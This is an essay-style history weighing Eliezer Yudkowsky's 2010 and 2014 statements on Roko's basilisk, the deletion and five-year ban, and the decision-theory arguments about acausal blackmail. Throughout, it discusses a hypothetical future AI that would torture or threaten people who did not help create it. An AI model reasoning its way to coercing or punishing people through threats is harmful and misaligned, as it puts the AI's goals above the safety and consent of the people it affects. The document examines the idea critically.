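Even without the exaggerated versions of the story, an outsider who couldn't read the deleted discussion had decent grounds for thinking that Yudkowsky was afraid of the basilisk. He wrote in capitals, banned the topic for years, and gave the motives of superintelligences as a reason for the ban. Some readers were distressed, and at least one person close to the institute thought the idea deserved serious attention. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* cites Michael Anissimov, the institute's former advocacy director, who wrote in 2013 that people were "being foolish" not to take it seriously.

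Bensinger answered the critics in October 2015, when he announced that the ban was over. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, he objected that Auerbach had called LessWrong users "freaked out" without establishing how many, if any, believed in the basilisk. He added that the sites which described the basilisk as a fundraising argument never cited anyone who had used it that way. Anissimov's remark shows that the idea had at least one defender, but not that anyone used it to raise money.

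Bensinger also put "a big part of the blame" for the myth on LessWrong's moderation, because the ban had left users with little opportunity to explain what they thought. He argued that if someone could plausibly have repaired Roko's argument, Yudkowsky made a mistake by drawing attention to it with a public scolding, and that if not, keeping the ban was an ineffective way to teach people to be careful with real information hazards.

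A commenter under Bensinger's post suspected that Yudkowsky had wanted publicity, since shouting is a bad way to suppress information. Someone replied that anger and haste were a simpler explanation, and hoped that Yudkowsky would have acted differently if he had thought the risk was severe. This is some evidence against reading the comment as proof of fear, but it's not very strong, because frightened people also act rashly.

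### Retellings in 2025 and 2026

Recent accounts still use Yudkowsky's reaction to make the basilisk interesting. In March 2025, Liron Shapira's podcast introduced it as the idea that made Yudkowsky "freak out". The same month, the headline of James Felton's IFLScience article, *Roko's Basilisk*, described it as a "banned" thought experiment that readers might regret reading about, although the ban had ended more than nine years earlier.

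The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, the central figure of a group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had written about coming to expect eternal torture by "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" for trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little. LaSota's case shows that such ideas can come to preoccupy someone, but it isn't evidence of what Yudkowsky believed in 2010.

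The July 2026 blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* is more careful in some ways. It acknowledges that some people who worry about AI say they don't believe in any version of the basilisk, and it quotes LessWrong's own explanation that the ban was part of a general policy on information hazards. It mainly argues that the story shows how much power rationalists ascribe to superintelligence, which could be true even if Yudkowsky was never afraid of Roko's AI. However, it relies on Slate for how the basilisk affected readers, and repeats Auerbach's sentence about "several LessWrong users" as fact.

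## What Yudkowsky said in 2014 and 2015, tested against the 2010 text

Yudkowsky's fullest answers date from the summer of 2014, after a Slate article brought the story to a wide audience. On 20 July, three days after the article appeared, he commented on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that even if the idea were broadly right, its victim would have to understand the future AI in finer technical detail than anyone alive did, including himself. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes the comment in a note, along with his comparison to the Necronomicon, the forbidden book in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He wrote that you would need fairly detailed knowledge of the monster Cthulhu before Cthulhu started trying to eat your soul.

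### Why he thought the basilisk would not work

Yudkowsky gave his objections at length on Reddit, apparently in August 2014. The Alignment Forum article that reproduces them gives only the year, but the reference list in Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* dates one of his comments on r/Futurology to 4 August.

Yudkowsky began with the objection, which other users had made in 2010, that punishing past decisions would only waste the AI's resources. He called this the most blatant obstacle but did not rely on it. The objection holds under causal decision theory, which also advises defecting in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. His own timeless decision theory was one of several that challenged that advice. He granted that most of these challenges also count against the objection if you formalise blackmail in the same way.

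Yudkowsky put more weight on what the victim would have to know. Under his theory, even two agents who both want to cooperate must first know certain things about each other. He wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me," knew enough to set themselves up for blackmail, even if they tried.

He also argued that a blackmailer would rather bluff. With the invented numbers used earlier for the 2010 comment, a blackmailer gains 10 units if the victim complies and loses 1 if it carries out a punishment. Let *p* be the chance that the victim complies. A blackmailer that punishes every refusal gets 10*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, while one that only bluffs gets 10*p*. At *p* = 50%, punishing yields 4.5 units and bluffing yields 5.

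This changes if victims can tell when a blackmailer is bluffing, because nobody then gives in to a bluffer. Bluffing earns nothing, and real punishment still earns 4.5. But detecting a bluff requires very detailed knowledge of the blackmailer, and Yudkowsky asked why anyone would go to so much trouble to acquire it.

Yudkowsky wrote this "with some reluctance". He thought experts should not discuss a possible information hazard, even to explain why it fails, because somebody might repair it. He said he was withholding other obstacles to the basilisk working for this reason. That makes his position harder to check, but he did conclude that "so far as I know, Roko's Basilisk does not work".

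In another Reddit comment, he wrote that the probability of a Friendly AI torturing people who didn't help it exist was "~0", and added "nor did I ever say otherwise". RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes this without a date. A user in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, the LessWrong thread about the November 2014 comic, said they had read the figure a few minutes earlier, so Yudkowsky had written it by then.

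The "~0" covers only a Friendly AI that punishes people for not helping. Yudkowsky gave no figure for acausal blackmail by other kinds of AI. He also wrote that if he had expected some design to behave this way, he "would just build a different AI instead". Roko had recommended the same thing in 2010 when he asked the institute to replace CEV, but they disagreed about whether CEV had the flaw.

He added that under his decision theories, rational agents should ignore blackmail, including "meta-blackmail threats and so on", by which he presumably meant threats to punish people for ignoring threats. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a user called Jiro raised the problem that an AI could commit itself to punishing everyone who refuses to help, even though this gains it nothing once they have refused. It would lose a little in the worlds where people refuse anyway, but gain in the worlds where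 they help because they fear its reputation.

Another user replied that committing first means little when the two sides never interact, and that a future AI could more safely offer rewards to its makers. That user admitted they had not studied the matter in detail. Yudkowsky had no formal definition of a blackmail-free equilibrium, so he was more confident here than the mathematics justified.

### His account of the yelling and the deletion

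The Alignment Forum article also reproduces a longer, undated Reddit comment in which Yudkowsky explained his own behaviour. The comment is probably from August 2014, though people sometimes date it to 2015, perhaps because Rob Bensinger quoted it in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* on 5 October that year. By November 2014, a reader in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* was praising Yudkowsky's r/Futurology reply and crediting him with admitting that he "messed up with the original deletion". The longer comment opens with such an admission, which is absent from his list of objections.

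Yudkowsky wrote that he had yelled out of surprise and indignation, "to the point of genuine emotional shock". Roko believed he had invented an idea that would cause future AIs to torture people who had the thought, yet he promptly put it on the public internet, where by his own reasoning it would endanger his readers.

Yudkowsky said he then made a further error by not adding lengthy disclaimers that he did not believe Roko was right about CEV. The point seemed so obvious to him that he dropped CEV from the idea almost automatically and thought instead about the whole class of similar scenarios. He wrote that he had forgotten other people were not professionals in the field.

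Yudkowsky gave a different reason for deleting the post. He said he "was afraid some unknown variant of it might" be a real hazard, though he had not decided that the post itself probably was one. He also thought nobody could benefit from reading about any of these variants.

By Yudkowsky's account, he yelled at Roko because Roko believed the post was dangerous, but he deleted it because of the possible variants and the lack of any benefit. Readers of Bensinger's post could easily conclude that Roko's belief was also the reason for the deletion, because Bensinger's excerpt from the comment leaves out every sentence about variants. The omission also makes Yudkowsky sound less worried than he said he was.

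The argument for deletion can be put as an inequality. If a post brings readers a benefit *B* and has a probability *q* of causing a harm *H*, it does more good than harm on average only if *B* is greater than *qH*. If *B* is zero, the post does more harm than good on average for any *q* above zero. This is why Yudkowsky could write that the probability of the basilisk being true was irrelevant.

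The inequality leaves out the harm that deleting the post could do, which turned out to be large, and the chance that deleting it would make more people read it. It's also doubtful that *B* was zero. In the comments under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, the user V_V argued that if a proposed AI design might fail catastrophically, people should discuss the failure in public so that they can either refute the argument or drop the design. LessWrong was then the main forum for such questions.

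A defender of Yudkowsky replied that people should have discussed the basilisk privately first if it was a real danger, and that otherwise the argument was bad and hardly worth discussing. V_V answered that no private channel reached everyone who might build an AI, and that somebody else could come up with the same argument later. I think V_V is right that Roko had a reason to publish, since Roko was arguing against building such an AI. But Roko could have made the general point, that an AI might do terrible things for the greater good, without an example he thought put his readers at risk.

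### Whether he called the deletion a mistake

In the longer Reddit comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he "very foolishly yelled at him, called him an idiot, and then deleted the post". "Very foolishly" could apply to all three actions or mainly to the first. He added that he would not have responded if he had known how the affair would blow up. But further on he defended his reasoning at the time for deleting the post, writing that on his worldview "there was no reason not to".

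RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* says Yudkowsky used a stronger phrase, "a huge mistake", about removing the post, but the March 2021 copy has no footnote for it. The phrase does not appear in the Reddit passages that the Alignment Forum article reproduces, though these have gaps. Without the original, it is unsafe to quote the phrase as his.

As early as December 2010, a researcher, apparently Carl Shulman, wrote in a LessWrong discussion that deleting the post had clearly been a mistake because it had alarmed people and led more of them to read the post. The researcher said Yudkowsky also recognised the mistake.

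Another user immediately qualified this, saying that, as they understood it, Yudkowsky thought deleting the post was a mistake compared with privately asking Roko to take it down, but not compared with leaving it up. By this account, he would have preferred to persuade Roko quietly, or failing that to delete the post without anyone noticing, and only then to delete it openly. Roko wrote that same month that he would have agreed to remove it. This is one user's interpretation, but it fits the fact that Yudkowsky went on deleting discussion of the subject.

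He had not given up the policy by November 2014 either. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, he wrote that the thread was still there because he was "feeling too lethargic to delete it", and that people should talk about the basilisk somewhere else. He also defended having removed members from a LessWrong Facebook group some months earlier, several of whom had taken part in threads about the Slate article. He said he had removed people for stupid comments in general, and that those mocking the basilisk were only one group, though "a perfectly legitimate target".

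### What fits the 2010 comment

Yudkowsky had already made most of his 2014 objections, less confidently, in his July 2010 comment. There he doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about the blackmailer knew the "sufficient detail", and he was not sure he knew it himself. By 2014 he was saying that nobody on Earth did. In 2010 he also called ignoring blackmail an "obvious equilibrium" that still needed a proof, but he later presented it as what his theories imply. His confidence may have grown because he had thought about the problem for longer, or because he was now defending himself.

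The 2010 text also matches Yudkowsky's 2014 statement that he was angry with Roko for publishing the idea. In it, he complained about clever people who could not keep their mouths shut.

Yudkowsky did not write in 2010 that a Friendly AI would torture anyone, so his later statement "nor did I ever say otherwise" is consistent with the text. But he didn't deny it in his 2010 comment either. A user in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* was wrong to say that Yudkowsky's first comment stated his disbelief in the threat. He had only doubted that anyone knew enough to set it off.

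Other evidence from 2010 is better. Yudkowsky raised an objection about an opposing AI in the original discussion, and in December he remarked that the post was wrong. He had therefore rejected Roko's scenario in public within five months, well before journalists took an interest.

### What strains it

The hardest passage to reconcile with the later account is reason (b) for the ban, which was to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail. Yudkowsky did not mention unknown variants there. At the end of the comment he wrote that Roko himself had just done something that "potentially" increased such a motive. "Potentially" is consistent with the later explanation, but a reader in 2010 would not have guessed from the comment that he was mainly worried about ideas Roko had not posted.

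The 2010 line about "a genuinely dangerous thought" also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's later account. In context, it implies that Roko had had such a thought, but in 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that Roko's post was only "near in idea-space" to a class of potential hazards. The simplest explanation is that he was angry in 2010 and did not bother with the distinction. This is plausible, but it requires reading the 2010 comment more loosely than he wrote it.

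V_V argued against him under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* by quoting these and other passages from the comment. V_V concluded that even if Yudkowsky did not think Roko's argument was correct, he thought somebody could make it correct, and this scared him. V_V took this as a reason to reject Yudkowsky's explanation, but it is very close to what Yudkowsky had said about being afraid of an unknown variant. The defender in the thread made this point and listed three motives for the ban: preventing more nightmares, guarding against a variant that worked, and outrage at Roko.

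One critic guessed that Yudkowsky gave "some viable version" of the basilisk a probability of about 10%. The defender would have been greatly surprised to hear that he gave even 5% to a realistic quick fix that made the argument work on humans. The two were estimating slightly different things, and neither number came from Yudkowsky.

The length of the ban supports the critic's side. Outrage at Roko could explain an angry comment and a hasty deletion, but it poorly explains a ban on the whole subject that lasted a little over five years. The critic asked how the ban could have lasted that long unless the fear of a working version mattered a good deal. The defender had already conceded that this fear played some part, since there was a small chance of great harm.

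Another user compared Yudkowsky to a programmer who sees no security hole in his code but adds safeguards in case there is one. The critic replied that programmers find holes by letting other people examine the code, so secrecy makes it less safe. The comparison helps explain why Yudkowsky might have been cautious about an argument he rejected, but it doesn't justify a five-year ban. The ban may also have continued partly from habit, or because he was tired of the subject. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment* he joked that future superintelligences condemn people who talk about the basilisk to "an eternity of forum posts" about it.

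### Whether his explanation changed

Critics on LessWrong also complained that his explanations had varied. Sometimes he seemed to be protecting readers from distress, and at other times from blackmail. His statements up to the end of 2014 give this picture:

| Date | Reason for suppressing the subject | Roko's own scenario |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010, first comment | nightmares, and the motives of distant superintelligences | no verdict on a Friendly AI torturing people |
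| July 2010, deletion notice | psychological damage to readers | "hopefully" everything discussed was false |
| December 2010 | none in the comment that rejects the post | "in fact, wrong" |
| Probably August 2014 | an unknown variant might work, and readers gain nothing | obviously wrong |
| By November 2014 | none in the "~0" comment | probability "~0" |

Yudkowsky gave both kinds of reason in the same 2010 comment, so he did not switch from one to the other, but his emphasis changed. In 2014 unknown variants became his main reason, and he no longer mentioned the nightmares, at least in the passages that the Alignment Forum article reproduces. That omission is odd if he was trying to look better, since protecting upset readers was the more sympathetic reason, and he had said in 2010 that it was sufficient by itself.

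The critics have a stronger complaint about the Reddit thread that he started around the beginning of 2013, two and a half years after the post. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* says that he repeatedly told his opponents their arguments were flawed but would not say why, and that he tried to replace "basilisk" with an obscene name. His rule against explaining why a possible hazard fails accounts for his silence. But the silence also meant that nobody could test his explanation, and the insulting name made him look evasive. The article also says that he confirmed a user's summary of his views on Reddit, and takes this to mean that he did not consider open discussion of acausal trade with superintelligences provably safe. That fits a worry about a class of ideas.

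Some people went further and suggested he was lying. One commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* argued that Roko's conclusion follows if a future AI can torture people even after they die, has utilitarian values, and uses a decision theory like Yudkowsky's. The commenter thought Yudkowsky accepted all three premises and so should have believed the conclusion. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky would have had a reason to lie about it, because he wanted to suppress the argument.

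The reply was that the conclusion does not follow, because an agent that can commit to carrying out threats can also commit to ignoring them. Yudkowsky had recommended ignoring such threats in July 2010, in the comment that supposedly showed he accepted Roko's argument. He may have been wrong about the decision theory, but he already had a reason for rejecting the argument and did not need to invent one in 2014.

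The best independent support for his account comes from the December 2010 discussion. The researcher who called the deletion a mistake also wrote that Yudkowsky had held his views on the issue before Roko's post, and that the issue was more general than a Friendly AI project gone wrong. Yudkowsky gave nearly the same explanation in 2014. The researcher knew the people involved and wrote less than five months after the event. He or she was sympathetic to Yudkowsky, but had just criticised the deletion and had no obvious reason to invent this detail.

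Yudkowsky's own recollection deserves less weight because he wrote it about four years later, when the affair was embarrassing him and he knew which explanation would help. He warned readers, correctly, that they had no direct access to his reasons, but people are also unreliable about their own motives after that long. Evidence from 2010 supports his claims that he rejected Roko's scenario and was worried about a wider class of ideas, but only his memory supports his claim that it never occurred to him "for a fraction of a second" that Roko might be right about CEV.
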